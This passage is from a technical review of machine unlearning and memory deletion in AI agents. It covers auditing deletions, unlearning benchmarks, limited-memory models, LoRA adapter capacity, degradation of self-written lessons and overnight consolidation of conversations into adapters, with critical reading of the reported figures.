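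An independent auditor could combine undercover accounts with access to the operator's storage. The auditor would give each account a unique random phrase, delete the phrases in the usual way, wait until the promised deadline and then search all the files and backups. If a share r of deleted records survives, the chance that n planted phrases all miss the problem is

(1 − r)ⁿ.

If 1 percent of planted phrases survive, an auditor who plants 300 has about a 5 percent chance of finding none. The operator must not be able to recognize the test accounts, or it could treat them more carefully than real ones. The auditor should also plant facts such as a diagnosis, which summaries are more likely to keep.

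The result covers only the storage that the auditor searches. News Plaintiffs describe a separate set of 78 million ChatGPT conversations that OpenAI held with identifying details removed. A user who deletes a chat can't tell whether a copy remains in a set like that. The auditor therefore needs a complete list of everywhere the operator stores data, and Amazon's repeated errors with location data suggest that an operator may not have one.

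## Deleting a memory when the model or its tools can still supply the answer

An agent may still be able to supply a fact after the operator deletes every stored copy, because the base model learned it in training or a tool can look it up. Suppose the manager also mentions that a client's chief executive has diabetes. Newspapers reported this years ago and, unlike Ruth's diagnosis, it was in the assistant's training text. When the manager asks the assistant to forget it, the operator deletes the message and everything derived from it. A month later the assistant writes a briefing on the client, mentions the diabetes because the base model learned about it in training, and saves the briefing as a new note. The fact is then back in memory, with no link to the deleted message.

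In *Agentic Unlearning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) use the term "backflow" for a model supplying a fact that was deleted from its memory store. The term also covers the reverse, in which a model trained to forget a fact gets it back from a note that nobody deleted.

### Synchronized Backflow Unlearning

Wang and colleagues propose Synchronized Backflow Unlearning (SBU), which removes information first from memory and then from the weights to stop backflow in both directions.

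Like MemoRepair, SBU keeps a graph of what the agent made from each message. When a deletion request arrives, it adds the message to a blocklist that every search checks, then uses reference counts to find and remove items derived only from deleted messages. It then marks reflections as outdated and deletes the message and its embedding. It rebuilds the whole index once the blocklist exceeds 100 entries.

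SBU keeps derived items that also have other sources. This seems to conflict with its own formal definition of deletion, which requires removing everything reachable from the message. For example, a staffing note that combined Ruth's treatment with other people's holidays would stay in memory, with her diagnosis still in it, unless something rewrote it. MemoRepair and LinEra both withdraw notes like this.

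For the weights, SBU trains the model to minimize

L = CE(retain set) + λT² · KL(p ‖ p₀) on the forget set.

The first term is the ordinary training loss on questions the model should still answer. In the second, p is the model's prediction for a forget-set question, p₀ is the prediction of an untrained model with random weights, and KL measures how far apart they are. An untrained model gives almost every next word about the same probability, so this term pushes the model to do the same on forget-set questions. λ sets how much weight forgetting gets. T is a temperature that flattens both predictions before the comparison, and T² makes up for the weaker training signal this produces. In one set of tests, the best settings were λ = 1.5 and T = 2. The model forgot little when λ was below 0.5, and its accuracy on other questions fell to 66 percent when λ was 3 or more.

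This step changes the base weights for everyone who shares the model, although removable storage is supposed to leave those weights alone. It also makes little sense for Ruth's diagnosis, which the weights never contained. Training the assistant to give near-random predictions about her could reveal that there had been something to hide, because an assistant that had never heard of her illness would say it didn't know.

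### What the medical results show

Wang and colleagues tested SBU on II-Medical-8B, a model already fine-tuned on medical questions. They gave it a memory of 2,000 entries, from which it retrieved five per question. The main forget set was 100 questions from MedQA, a collection of professional board exam questions.

| Change | Correct on forget set | Correct on unseen questions | Membership inference AUC |
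|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.33% | 91.00% | 0.637 |
| Memory only | 85.67% | 88.33% | 0.621 |
| Weights only | 74.33% | 91.00% | 0.583 |
| Memory and weights | 73.00% | 92.50% | 0.552 |

Deleting the memories alone barely reduced accuracy, but deleting them and changing the weights reduced it to 73 percent. Wang and colleagues conclude that the two steps complement each other. But nearly all of the drop in accuracy came from changing the weights; adding memory deletion lowered it by only 1.33 points more. Memory deletion made a clearer difference to membership inference, where the ideal score is 0.5.

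Without any memory, the model answered 78 percent of MedQA questions correctly, because it had learned medicine in training. The high score after memory-only deletion is therefore not evidence that the agent retained anything it had stored. If an operator deletes a note about a drug's side effects, a medical model can usually still list them.

The scores on unseen questions make the result even harder to interpret. Before any deletion, the agent did slightly better on unseen questions than on the 100 questions in the forget set. If the two sets are about equally difficult, an agent that had never stored those 100 questions would probably also have answered around 90 percent of them correctly. Memory-only deletion left the agent's score fairly close to that level. SBU lowered the score far below it, which looks more like suppressing medical knowledge than undoing what the agent had stored.

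Another comparison, on medical entrance exam questions, even suggests that changing the weights may be unnecessary. Deleting the target entries left forget-set accuracy at 88.33 percent. Rebuilding the memory from the retained records, with the weights unchanged, lowered it to 72.00 percent, almost the same as SBU's 71.33. This is hard to explain if the model could answer from its training. The comparison may also be unreliable, because the same SBU figures appear elsewhere in the paper, under different column headings, as results for a larger forget set.

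None of these figures measures how often the agent wrote a deleted fact back into memory, and it remains unknown how common this backflow is in practice. Wang and colleagues present a case study of it, and in a demonstration the agent stopped retrieving a deleted item.

### AUBench: invented authors in weights, memory and search

Invented facts avoid the problem of prior knowledge, since they cannot have been in any model's original training data. In *Can Agents Truly Forget?*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026) introduce AUBench, which extends TOFU, a benchmark about 200 invented authors, to agents. They started with two models fine-tuned on all 200 authors and used three methods to make each model forget ten of them. They then tested each model alone, with notes supplied by mem0, with a search tool covering a fixed collection of 800 web pages, and with both.

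All three methods make the model less likely to give the answers it should forget. Gradient difference also trains it on the answers it should keep, while KL minimization keeps its predictions about the other authors close to the original model's. The third method, negative preference optimization (NPO), performed poorly in the relearning tests on news articles.

Lin and colleagues scored answers by the words they share with the reference answer:

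F1 = 2 × shared words / (words in the answer + words in the reference).

Before unlearning, Qwen3-8B scored 43.6 percent on the forgotten authors and 43.4 percent on the others. The table gives its scores after unlearning, with the forgotten authors first.

| Method | Model alone | With memory | With memory and search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 20.9 / 32.0 | 22.0 / 52.6 | 14.5 / 45.3 |
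| KL minimization | 16.8 / 19.1 | 30.1 / 48.8 | 36.9 / 63.0 |
| NPO | 21.9 / 24.7 | 27.5 / 51.6 | 18.3 / 52.8 |

KL minimization appeared to cause the most forgetting when the model worked alone and the least in the complete agent. Lin and colleagues rightly conclude that testing the model alone doesn't reliably predict what the agent will reveal. With the other model, Llama-3.1-8B, the ranking stayed the same.

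The reversal on Qwen is less surprising given the model's score on the authors it was supposed to remember. KL minimization had reduced that score almost as much as the score on forgotten authors, so the model had mostly become worse at answering questions about any author. KL minimization comes last in all three columns when the methods are ranked by the gap between the two scores. The complete agents also behaved differently. The KL minimization agent ran a search on only 0.5 percent of the questions about forgotten authors, so it answered almost entirely from its weights and the notes. The NPO agent left 30 percent of its answers blank, which lowered its score without showing that it had forgotten anything.

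### Did memory restore the forgotten authors?

Adding memory to the KL-minimized model raised its score on forgotten authors from 16.8 to 30.1 percent. Lin and colleagues take this as evidence that memory restored access to the forgotten facts. But they write in the caption to their main diagram that the shared memory and web pages "contain no record of the forget entity". If so, the memory could not have supplied the forgotten answers.

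Other parts of the paper suggest the opposite. Lin and colleagues describe a search collection with records for all 200 authors, and say they built it from the same profiles as the memory. They also give an example about Raven Marais, one of the forgotten authors, whose father was a lawyer and mother a zoologist. The model alone mentioned neither profession, but with memory it correctly said the mother was a zoologist.

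The scores mostly support the caption. Averaged over both models and all three methods, memory raised the score on retained authors from 34.9 to 56.8 percent, but on forgotten authors only from 29.7 to 33.7 percent. If the memory had covered all authors equally, the two gains should have been more alike. With gradient difference on Qwen, the gain was 20.6 points for retained authors and 1.1 points for forgotten authors.

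Something else may therefore have raised the KL-minimized model's score, possibly the measure itself. If the reference answer is "Raven Marais's father was a lawyer" and the model writes "Raven Marais's father was a dentist", six of the seven words match (counting the possessive "s" as a word) and the wrong answer scores 86 percent. Notes about other authors could help a damaged model phrase an answer without supplying any forgotten fact. They could also trigger recall of something that unlearning had only suppressed, which might explain the zoologist. The leak would then come from the weights, and deleting more notes would not fix it directly.

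The experiment recorded what the agent retrieved for every question, so searching those records for the names of the ten forgotten authors could settle whether the memory contained them. Another test would be to give the same memory to a model never trained on those authors. Lin and colleagues describe such a reference agent but report no scores for it.

### Reacquisition through tools

An agent can also relearn a deleted fact by looking it up. AUBench provides little evidence about whether agents do this, because adding only the search tool lowered average scores from 29.7 to 12.9 percent on forgotten authors and from 34.9 to 17.3 percent on the rest. Qwen returned blank answers to between 24 and 58 percent of questions. Agents that struggle to find authors they are supposed to know are a poor test of whether search can recover forgotten ones. If the caption is right, the forgotten authors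 were also missing from the material the agents could search.

*Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools* (2026) tests this more directly, using real public figures and published books. It applies unlearning to a model, then compares how the model does alone and as an agent with external tools. The agent may recover what its weights have lost, since outside sources cover these people and books. A second round of training teaches the agent not to use tools to recover the unlearned information. This round includes unrelated tool tasks so that the agent doesn't learn to stop using tools altogether.

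Training an agent not to look something up is suppression, since the agent could still find the information with a search. If the assistant can open the personnel file containing Ruth's diagnosis, a better option is for the firm to revoke the assistant's access to the file, which doesn't require changing any weights. The firm would also have to revoke access to the mailbox and any other system that mentions her illness, and the assistant could no longer use those systems for other work. Revoking access to the firm's own systems wouldn't stop an assistant that can search the web from learning about the chief executive's diabetes. The operator can delete what the manager said, but can't realistically promise that the assistant will never mention it again.

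### Limited Memory Language Models

A base model that memorized fewer facts in training could supply fewer answers after a deletion. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, propose training models to look facts up in a database instead of memorizing them. Later work calls these Limited Memory Language Models (LMLMs).

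Before training, another model adds lookups to the text, so that a sentence about Napoleon becomes, roughly,

Napoleon was born on [Napoleon, birth date → August 15, 1769] August 15, 1769.

Training then leaves out the values that lookups return. If V is the set of positions these values occupy, the model minimizes

L = −Σ log p(xₜ | all earlier tokens), summed over every position t outside V.

Training does not reward the model for predicting the date inside the brackets. The model does learn to predict the date that follows, but it can do so by copying, so training does little to make it memorize Napoleon's birthday. To delete a fact, an operator removes its entry from the database. On TOFU, after the entries for 5 percent of the authors were removed, the model passed the standard statistical test of forgetting and kept its other abilities.

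A test like this can't tell whether a correct answer after deletion came from the weights or from another database entry. Raeesi and Roed (2026), in *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, separate the two by asking each question in three conditions: with the full database, with the fact deleted and lookups working, and with the fact deleted and lookups disabled. If o is the deleted answer, they count

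leakage from the weights when the answer without lookups is o, and

recovery through retrieval when the answer with lookups is o but the answer without them is not.

One study tested a model with 382 million parameters on 2,038 facts, asking about each in six ways, which made 12,228 comparisons. For each fact, it deleted the database entry and every version of that entry under another name. With lookups disabled, the model gave the deleted answer 0.11 percent of the time. With lookups working, how often it gave the deleted answer depended on what else the database contained.

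| Database | Correct before deletion | Recovered after deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Original database, built from Wikipedia | 46% | 0.7% |
| One entry per fact | 33% | 3.7% |
| Facts stored under alternative names | 33% | 6.2% |
| Extra entries on the same subject with other answers | 46% | 7.2% |
| Extra entries leading to the same answer | 33% | 13.6% |

In one example from the last database, the team deleted the entry that gave Washington, D.C. as the capital of the United States. The model retrieved another entry, which gave the city as the seat of the "Government of United States", and still answered correctly. Similarly, an operator could delete the entry for Ruth's diagnosis but leave one that gives multiple sclerosis as the reason for her Tuesday appointments.

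The 13.6 percent average understates how badly deletion can fail. On direct questions about countries in that database, the model was right about 63 percent of the time before deletion and still gave the deleted answer 45.6 percent of the time afterwards. It recovered no deleted answers about politicians, but it couldn't answer those questions before deletion either. Some of the recovery also depends on a setting that made the system use the closest entry even when none was similar enough to the question. Returning nothing in such cases might reduce recovery, but the system could then miss facts the operator wants to keep.

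### How much the weights still know

The 0.11 percent figure probably understates how much knowledge the weights contain. In an example from Raeesi and Roed, a disabled lookup returned the word "unknown". According to Zhao and colleagues, the model has no training for this situation, so it may have failed even where its weights contained the answer.

Other tests found considerably more knowledge. With the database disabled, Zhao and colleagues' model of the same size correctly completed 38.5 percent of the statements in T-REx, a set of factual sentences with a word missing. A standard model completed 52.0 percent. Some of the missing words are easy to guess, such as the profession of an Indian man in the film business. An answer also counted as correct if it appeared anywhere in the model's first five words.

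In *Co-LMLM*, Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested a newer version with lookups blocked, so the model had to answer in plain text. The larger, 360-million-parameter model answered 13.5 percent of questions about relatively obscure subjects, compared with 16.2 percent for a standard model and 46.5 percent when the larger model could use its database. On T-REx, it scored 27.4 percent without lookups, compared with 46.3 percent for the standard model. This kind of training therefore keeps some facts out of the weights, but an operator can't assume that a deleted entry was the only place the model had the answer.

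### Testing each channel against an agent that never knew

A proper test starts with facts the base model could not know, such as random codes and invented people's illnesses. The tester can check this by asking the base model about them first. As Saleh and colleagues did, the tester then compares an agent that received and deleted the facts with an otherwise identical one that never received them. For each combination of channels c, such as memory without tools, the comparison is

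D(c) = P(correct after receiving and deleting the fact) − P(correct without ever receiving it).

Exact deletion requires D(c) to be zero for every combination. Revocation also requires the first probability to be no higher than guessing would give. In the chief executive example, both agents might name diabetes every time, so D(c) would be zero even though nothing had been revoked.

| Memory | Tools | Possible sources of a correct answer |
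|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | Base weights, an adapter or a guess |
| On | Off | Also a surviving note, or other notes that imply the fact |
| Off | On | Weights, or an outside source such as a mailbox |
| On | On | Any of these, alone or together |

The LMLM results show that turning a channel off should mean blocking the agent from using it at all, rather than having it return "unknown". A tester should also try memory and tools together, because the agent might learn from a note where to search.

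With removable storage, the tester can build an agent that never saw the deleted information by leaving out some messages. Testing unlearning in weights requires training a second model, and one such model is not enough. When *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) repeated this kind of training, its measurements for individual facts shifted by up to 0.93 nats at the 90th percentile, or a factor of about 2.5 in probability. Agents' answers also vary by chance, so the tester must run each agent several times to tell a leak from ordinary variation.

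Asking for the fact directly may miss evidence scattered across other notes. *MemCut* includes baselines that try to remove this evidence after the original disclosure and the records derived from it have been deleted. They retrieve 20 related messages and delete ten. No fact had more than ten supporting messages, and deleting at most five of the right ones would have been enough to prevent the inference. If a fact is still recoverable, the tester can check whether the search missed the evidence or the baseline found it but deleted the wrong messages, and so whether to improve the search or the selection.

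Testing for backflow requires a different set of facts, because a model can't regenerate what it never learned. A tester could train invented facts into a model, store the same facts in the agent's memory, and then delete only the memories. The agent would then do ordinary work for several sessions while the tester counted how many of the facts reappeared in its new notes. A second agent that used the same trained model but had never stored the facts would show how many would have appeared anyway.

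The test also has to catch deletions that go too far. Xie and colleagues compare an agent that received a request to forget with one that didn't, asking both an unrelated question, such as what the user's usual work schedule is. If only the agent that received no request can answer, the deletion removed too much. They also check that the agent can learn a new fact of the same kind as the deleted one. After the firm changes its lock, the office assistant should no longer know 4271, but it still has to remember the new code.

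## What an agent loses when its base weights stay frozen

An operator who freezes the base weights can no longer improve an agent by training the whole model on its experience. An office assistant, for example, can still learn through notes and adapters, but it may learn less. It may recall facts less reliably, as when a search misses the note with the new door code, and it may be slower to pick up skills, such as filing invoices the way the office wants them. What it learns from one user may also never help another, so assistants at different firms may repeat the same mistakes.

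Most experiments measure the loss of skill, if skill includes matching a user's tastes and writing style. Others measure how much information an adapter can hold, which limits how many facts the agent can recall from it. The third loss is largely unmeasured because these experiments don't compare an assistant that learns from many users with one that learns from a single user.

### Retrieval and adapters on the LaMP benchmark

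*Comparing Retrieval-Augmentation and Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Salemi and Zamani, 2024, updated 2025) is the broadest comparison of the two removable options. It uses LaMP, a benchmark of seven tasks in which the right answer depends on the user. Each user has a profile of past records. In one task, the model chooses which of two papers a researcher would cite, and the profile holds the titles and abstracts of the researcher's own papers. In another, it picks one of 15 tags for a film, and the profile holds films the user has already tagged. Across tasks, the average profile ranges from 16 tweets to 205 news articles.

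For retrieval, the system copied four items from the user's profile into the context window. The best version chose a search method for each question. For adapters, Salemi and Zamani trained a LoRA adapter for each user on that user's profile alone, making 50 passes through it. They turned each record into a training example, such as predicting the user's tag from a film's description. The base model, FlanT5-XXL with 11 billion parameters, stayed frozen throughout.

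The table shows each method's best score. The last four tasks use ROUGE-1, which measures how many words the answer shares with what the user wrote.

| Task | No personalization | Adapter | Retrieval | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a citation (accuracy) | 50.2% | 50.6% | 67.2% | 67.1% |
| Tagging films (accuracy) | 35.9% | 36.0% | 43.0% | 43.1% |
| Predicting product ratings (average error, lower is better) | 0.308 | 0.301 | 0.264 | 0.259 |
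| News headlines | 17.6 | 17.8 | 20.3 | 20.4 |
| Paper titles | 47.8 | 47.8 | 48.3 | 48.1 |
| Email subjects | 33.5 | 34.3 | 43.3 | 43.7 |
| Rewriting tweets | 44.9 | 44.9 | 46.1 | 46.0 |

On average, adapters improved on the unpersonalized model by 1.07 percent, retrieval by 14.92 percent and the two together by 15.98 percent. An operator who used retrieval alone would have lost only about one percentage point of improvement, and would have had no adapters to store or to retrain after a deletion. The 37,560 adapters took up about 18 terabytes.

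### Why adapters gained so little

Salemi and Zamani's main explanation is that each user supplies too little data. An adapter must learn a general pattern from the user's examples. It can memorize 16 tweets, but so few give little evidence of which features are habits rather than accidents. Retrieval adds relevant examples to the prompt of a model that can already imitate them.

To test this, they took the users whose results changed and recorded whether personalization had helped or hurt. In five of the seven tasks, adapters were more likely to help users with larger profiles. Overall, retrieval was less likely to help these users, perhaps because the best records are harder to find in a large profile. The paper-title task was an exception for adapters, possibly because senior researchers have long lists of papers that their coauthors wrote. These are only correlations, and they ignore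 how large each gain was.

The experiment's design may also have limited the adapters' gains. For the citation task, the adapter was trained to write an abstract from a title, which is quite different from choosing a reference. All the adapters were confined to the model's attention layers, a choice that did poorly in later tests. The largest gain, 2.4 percent, came on emails, the only private collection. The base model's training data probably included much of the public text in the other tasks, so LaMP may understate what adapters can learn from a firm's own records.

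Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Accurate*, dispute that the amount of data matters much. They retested six of the tasks with Llama-2-7B and grouped users by how varied each user's history was. Among users with the most varied histories, retrieval tagged 59.4 percent of films correctly and adapters 52.7 percent. Among those with the most uniform histories, adapters led by 68.0 to 66.7 percent. Among users with similarly varied histories, the amount of data hardly changed which method did better.

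This correction is useful, but the main comparison included only the ten users with the longest histories in each group, so it provides little evidence about people with almost no data. It also includes no score for the unpersonalized model, so readers can't tell how much the adapters had learned. Both explanations may be right, since a uniform history gives an adapter more examples of each pattern.

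Yang and colleagues got the best results by training the adapter on a user's most typical records and leaving the rest to retrieval. For the most varied users, putting 30 percent of records in the adapter raised film-tagging accuracy to 60.9 percent. The system also answered 14 to 47 percent faster than the best alternative, because it could skip retrieval for typical questions. *Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning* reports that an earlier system, OPPU, which also combined per-user adapters with retrieval, beat methods that only change the prompt. A firm that expects deletion requests could keep sensitive records out of the adapter, even typical ones.

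### When an adapter matches full training

Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) compares adapters with training all the weights, using larger datasets than LaMP. LaMP lacks this comparison because nobody trained a full model for each user. The Thinking Machines team trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models on collections of instructions and worked reasoning problems, with LoRA ranks from 1 to 512. They tried many learning rates for each setting, since the best rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full training.

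High-rank LoRA adapters learned as quickly as the full model and reached about the same loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. To do this, they had to cover all the layers, especially the MLP layers, which process each token separately and contain most of the parameters. On Llama-3.1-8B, an adapter on the attention layers alone did worse than one on the MLP layers with about the same number of parameters. Adapters also needed enough capacity for the information in the data. Small adapters matched full training at first, then fell behind at a point that depended on their rank. Even when both conditions were met, adapters sometimes did worse than full training if each training step used a large batch of examples.

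Thinking Machines Lab estimates that memorizing a dataset takes at most about 1 bit per token, and cites earlier work in which models stored about 2 bits per parameter. An adapter with P parameters should therefore have room for n tokens if

2P ≥ n.

Storing 100 million tokens of a firm's correspondence in an adapter would take up to 50 million parameters, which on Llama-3.1-8B means a rank of about 18 across all layers. An adapter could easily hold a typical office archive, but not the trillions of tokens used to pretrain a model.

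Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, measured capacity directly by training adapters to memorize random 64-token sequences, each containing exactly 704 bits. Random text has no grammar or common phrases, so a model can only predict it better than chance by storing it. The table shows the results for a small model after the longest training.

| Trained part | Parameters | Bits per parameter | Approximate total |
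|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 2.2 million | 3.95 | 8.7 million bits |
| All layers, rank 16 | 197,000 | 3.40 | 670,000 bits |
| All layers, rank 1 | 12,000 | 2.39 | 29,000 bits |
| MLP layers, rank 5 | 38,000 | 3.06 | 118,000 bits |
| Attention layers, rank 8 | 37,000 | 2.03 | 75,000 bits |

A large adapter stored almost as much per parameter as the whole model, but it had far fewer parameters, so the full model could still store about 13 times as much. In a shorter test on Qwen2.5-0.5B, attention layers were at a much greater disadvantage, storing 0.53 bits per parameter compared with 2.27 for MLP layers.

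Even the lower figure suggests that LaMP's adapters had more than enough capacity. An average email profile contains about 25,000 tokens, or 25,000 bits by the estimate above. The smallest adapters had around 14 million parameters, enough to store about 7 million bits at 0.53 bits each. The small number of examples therefore limited what the adapters could learn, and a higher rank would not have solved that.

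Findings differ on whether one large adapter or several small ones use parameters more efficiently. Tan and colleagues found that storage per parameter rose with rank, while *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026) found that lower ranks can be more efficient and suggests dividing knowledge among many small adapters. The second study tested knowledge instead of random sequences, which may explain the difference. This division would also make deletion easier.

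### Skills take less room than facts

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding its successful attempts. In Thinking Machines Lab's tests on mathematics problems, even rank-1 adapters matched full training, because the reward for each attempt carries only about 1 bit of information. Training on 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each supplies at most about 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has 3 million parameters.

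How an adapter is trained matters for deletion as well as capability. Tan and colleagues planted secrets in the answers of a training set, then trained the same type of adapter in two ways. Training on the answers stored 92 percent of the information in two-digit secrets and 60 percent in eight-digit ones. GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, stored none of it, because the model rarely or never guessed a secret correctly and so had nothing to be rewarded for. On three-digit addition, training on the answers stored about three times as much information about particular examples as GRPO did at the same accuracy.

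A firm could therefore use rewards to train an adapter for filing invoices and keep client details in external memory. The adapter would probably contain few of those details, but erasing them from memory would still fall short of exact deletion, because the examples influenced the adapter's training. The firm would also need thousands of tasks with results it could check automatically. One office may never produce that many, so it may benefit little from an adapter's ability in principle to match full training.

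Freezing the base weights also has an advantage. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) reports that models trained with LoRA forget less of what they already knew than models whose weights are all trained, although LoRA is more sensitive to the learning rate.

### Lessons that get worse with rewriting

An agent can also try to learn skills without training anything, by writing itself lessons such as "check the purchase order before filing an invoice". Many systems have a model revise these lessons after every task. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the lessons often helped at first and then became harmful.

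One test used 19 visual puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without any memory. After the model repeatedly revised its lessons from those puzzles, with the correct solutions available each time, its accuracy on them fell from 100 to about 54 percent. When it wrote its lessons from all the puzzles at once, accuracy stayed at 100 percent.

A larger test repeated the experiment ten times on 33 puzzles. Average accuracy was 58.5 percent without memory, 55.1 percent after one pass through the puzzles and 38.5 percent after ten. The no-memory figure may be slightly too high, because the team chose puzzles the model could solve without memory. That selection does not inflate the drop between the first and tenth passes.

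More capable agents did not avoid the decline. Zhang and colleagues let four models inspect, revise and delete their own lessons over 400 steps.

| Model | No memory | Best with memory | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

Claude Sonnet 5 still did better with memory than without it, but GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse. Padding the prompt to about 790,000 tokens changed accuracy by less than 4 points, so the length of the memory did not cause the worse results.

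Stored lessons deteriorate as the model revises them. It combines tasks that only look alike, or drops the conditions under which a lesson applies. An assistant might learn that one supplier's invoices need a manager's approval, then shorten this to "invoices need approval" and hold up every supplier's invoices. The next revision starts from the shortened version, so the mistake persists.

Zhang and colleagues separated these effects by changing what GPT-5.4 could do at each update. The model scored 43.2 percent with ordinary rewriting, 64.0 percent when it could add and delete lessons but not edit them, and 70.0 percent when it could only add lessons, without seeing the earlier ones. Keeping the original records and writing no lessons gave the best result, 76.6 percent.

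Original records did not do best in every comparison, and they eventually become too long to fit in the context window. The results are still encouraging for removable storage, because the records that helped the agent most are also the easiest to delete. A lesson rewritten a hundred times may depend on a hundred users' messages, and under LinEra's rule, deleting any one of those messages would require deleting the lesson too. These tests did not include a model trained on the same experience, so they measure a weakness of written lessons rather than everything an agent loses when its weights stay frozen. Training memories into the weights can retain more, but the memories are then no longer easy to delete.

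### Mistakes that agents copy from their own records

Keeping original records works less well when they contain errors. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found that when a new task closely resembles a stored one, agents tend to produce a similar answer, whether or not the old answer was right. If the assistant once filed a repair bill under office supplies, it may file the next one there too and store that mistake as another example.

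The experiments used agents that query hospital records, plan a car's path and identify network attacks, mostly using GPT-4o-mini. Each agent began with 100 or 180 examples and then worked through 1,200 to 2,392 tasks under one of four rules for saving its results.

| What the agent saved | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Everything | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
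| Results a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Results that matched the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Agents did worse when they saved everything than when they saved nothing new. The team also built an ideal memory for the driving agent by replacing each stored path with the correct one. When the agent saved everything, the gap between the ideal memory and the real one widened over time, which suggests that the errors were spreading. The best results required checking every answer against the correct one, which an office would have to do by hand.

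Deleting records could improve performance. When the team removed examples that had repeatedly led to poor results, accuracy on hospital records rose from 38.9 to 42.7 percent. A stricter policy reached 42.9 percent with 248 records instead of 1,012. But with a language model as judge, removing seemingly unhelpful examples lowered accuracy on network attacks from 60.7 to 53.1 percent. In the 2026 conference version, Xiong and colleagues point out that the results of later tasks can indicate the quality of stored examples without separate labeling.

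Deleting a bad example doesn't undo the mistakes an agent has already made by copying it. An operator who uses lineage records to find every summary of Ruth's diagnosis could also use them to find every invoice the assistant filed by following the wrong example.

### Lessons that never reach other users

If a supplier changes its invoice format, one firm's assistant may work out how to read it, but every other firm's assistant has to do the same from scratch. Training the shared base weights could spread the lesson to all of them. With frozen weights, an operator could still share the lesson through a common memory store or adapter that it can delete later. The obstacle to sharing is the need to keep users' information separate. A lesson about invoices may be harmless, but one about scheduling around a colleague's infusions could reveal that colleague's illness to strangers.

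Earlier systems kept a common pool of adapters trained on several users' data. Salemi and Zamani considered this sharing a privacy risk and excluded it. The small gains they found from adapters therefore reflect what a model can learn from one person's records, and may be a poor guide to what it could learn from thousands of people's.

To measure the missing benefit, a researcher could train one adapter on many users' data and separate adapters on individual users' data, then test them all on people whose data wasn't used in training. The difference would probably be greatest on a user's first day, when there are no records to retrieve or train on. LaMP can't test that case because it gives every user a profile.

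## Consolidation: training an agent's memories into weights

An agent that stores its lessons as text can corrupt them when it rewrites them, and every note it retrieves takes up space in its context window. Consolidation avoids both problems by training what the agent has learned into weights. After consolidating March's conversations, the office assistant could keep Ruth's Tuesdays free with nothing about her in its context window. Whether anyone can later make it forget her diagnosis depends on which weights the training changed and what the operator saved during it.

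### Training an adapter overnight

*Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* (Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues, 2026) proposes an assistant that works normally during the day and trains on its conversations in three stages at night.

In the first stage, reflection, another language model (Claude Sonnet 4) reads the conversations three times and lists the facts, preferences and corrections worth keeping. In the second, synthesis, the same model turns each item into 20 short exchanges that the user might have later. For Ruth's diagnosis, the user might ask in one exchange whether she can chair a meeting on Tuesday and in another why she is away. The model often describes the same fact differently in each of the three readings, so each fact ends up with roughly 40 to 60 exchanges. This variety matters because a model trained on only one wording often fails to recall the fact when a question uses another.

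The third stage trains a rank-16 LoRA adapter on these exchanges while the base model, Qwen2.5-7B, stays frozen. In the morning the assistant starts with an empty context window and the new adapter attached. The method still keeps the user's information in removable storage, but moves it out of readable text.

The team tested this on ten generated conversations about software projects, each 50,000 to 65,000 tokens long. They compared it with compaction, which coding assistants use when a conversation outgrows the context window. In the compaction test, the model replaced the conversation with a summary about one sixth as long, then worked through about 60,000 tokens of new material on the same project. After three of these cycles, the team asked 1,146 questions about the ten original conversations. The team had trained the adapters on facts from the original conversations and the later material,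 and gave the models using them only the question.

| What the model had | Preferences (184 questions) | Lessons from mistakes (154) | Project facts (808) | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 31.8% | 9.1% | 7.7% | 11.8% |
| Summary and latest material, after three cycles | 62.0% | 36.3% | 31.5% | 36.8% |
| Adapter, no text | 94.3% | 74.6% | 78.2% | 80.4% |
| Full original conversation | 91.1% | 93.0% | 89.3% | 90.1% |

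The adapter beat compaction in all ten conversations, scoring between 73.8 and 87.3 percent. Compaction caused most of its accuracy loss in the first cycle, which lowered accuracy from 90.1 to 43.2 percent.

A gap of 43.6 points is large, but compaction is a weak baseline because it discards the original text. Dennis and colleagues did not test an agent that keeps the conversations and searches them, as most external memories do. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the conversations, the training exchanges and the test questions, and it also judged the answers. The training exchanges had the same format as the test questions, and the team used test scores to choose the number of training passes. These choices may have favored the adapter, though probably not by enough to explain the whole gap. The results cover only software projects, and the team did not measure whether training weakened the model's other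 abilities or its refusals of unsafe requests. An office might also need better recall of exact details such as door codes, because the adapter got more than a fifth of the project facts, which are similar, wrong.

### Why deleting the conversation revokes nothing

With an adapter attached, the model's answer to a question q depends on q, W₀ + BA and chance, so the model can answer without the text that the adapter learned from. Suppose the operator responds to the manager's request in June by deleting the March conversation, every summary of it and every index entry. The assistant then has an adapter and no text, like the models in the test, which answered 80.4 percent of questions correctly.

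The operator therefore has to treat the adapter as another derived memory. Deleting it removes everything the assistant consolidated from that user. To remove only the diagnosis, the operator can delete it from the list of facts and train a new adapter on the rest. This fits well with the procedure Dennis and colleagues tested, which trained a fresh adapter after each cycle on the facts from all the conversations so far.

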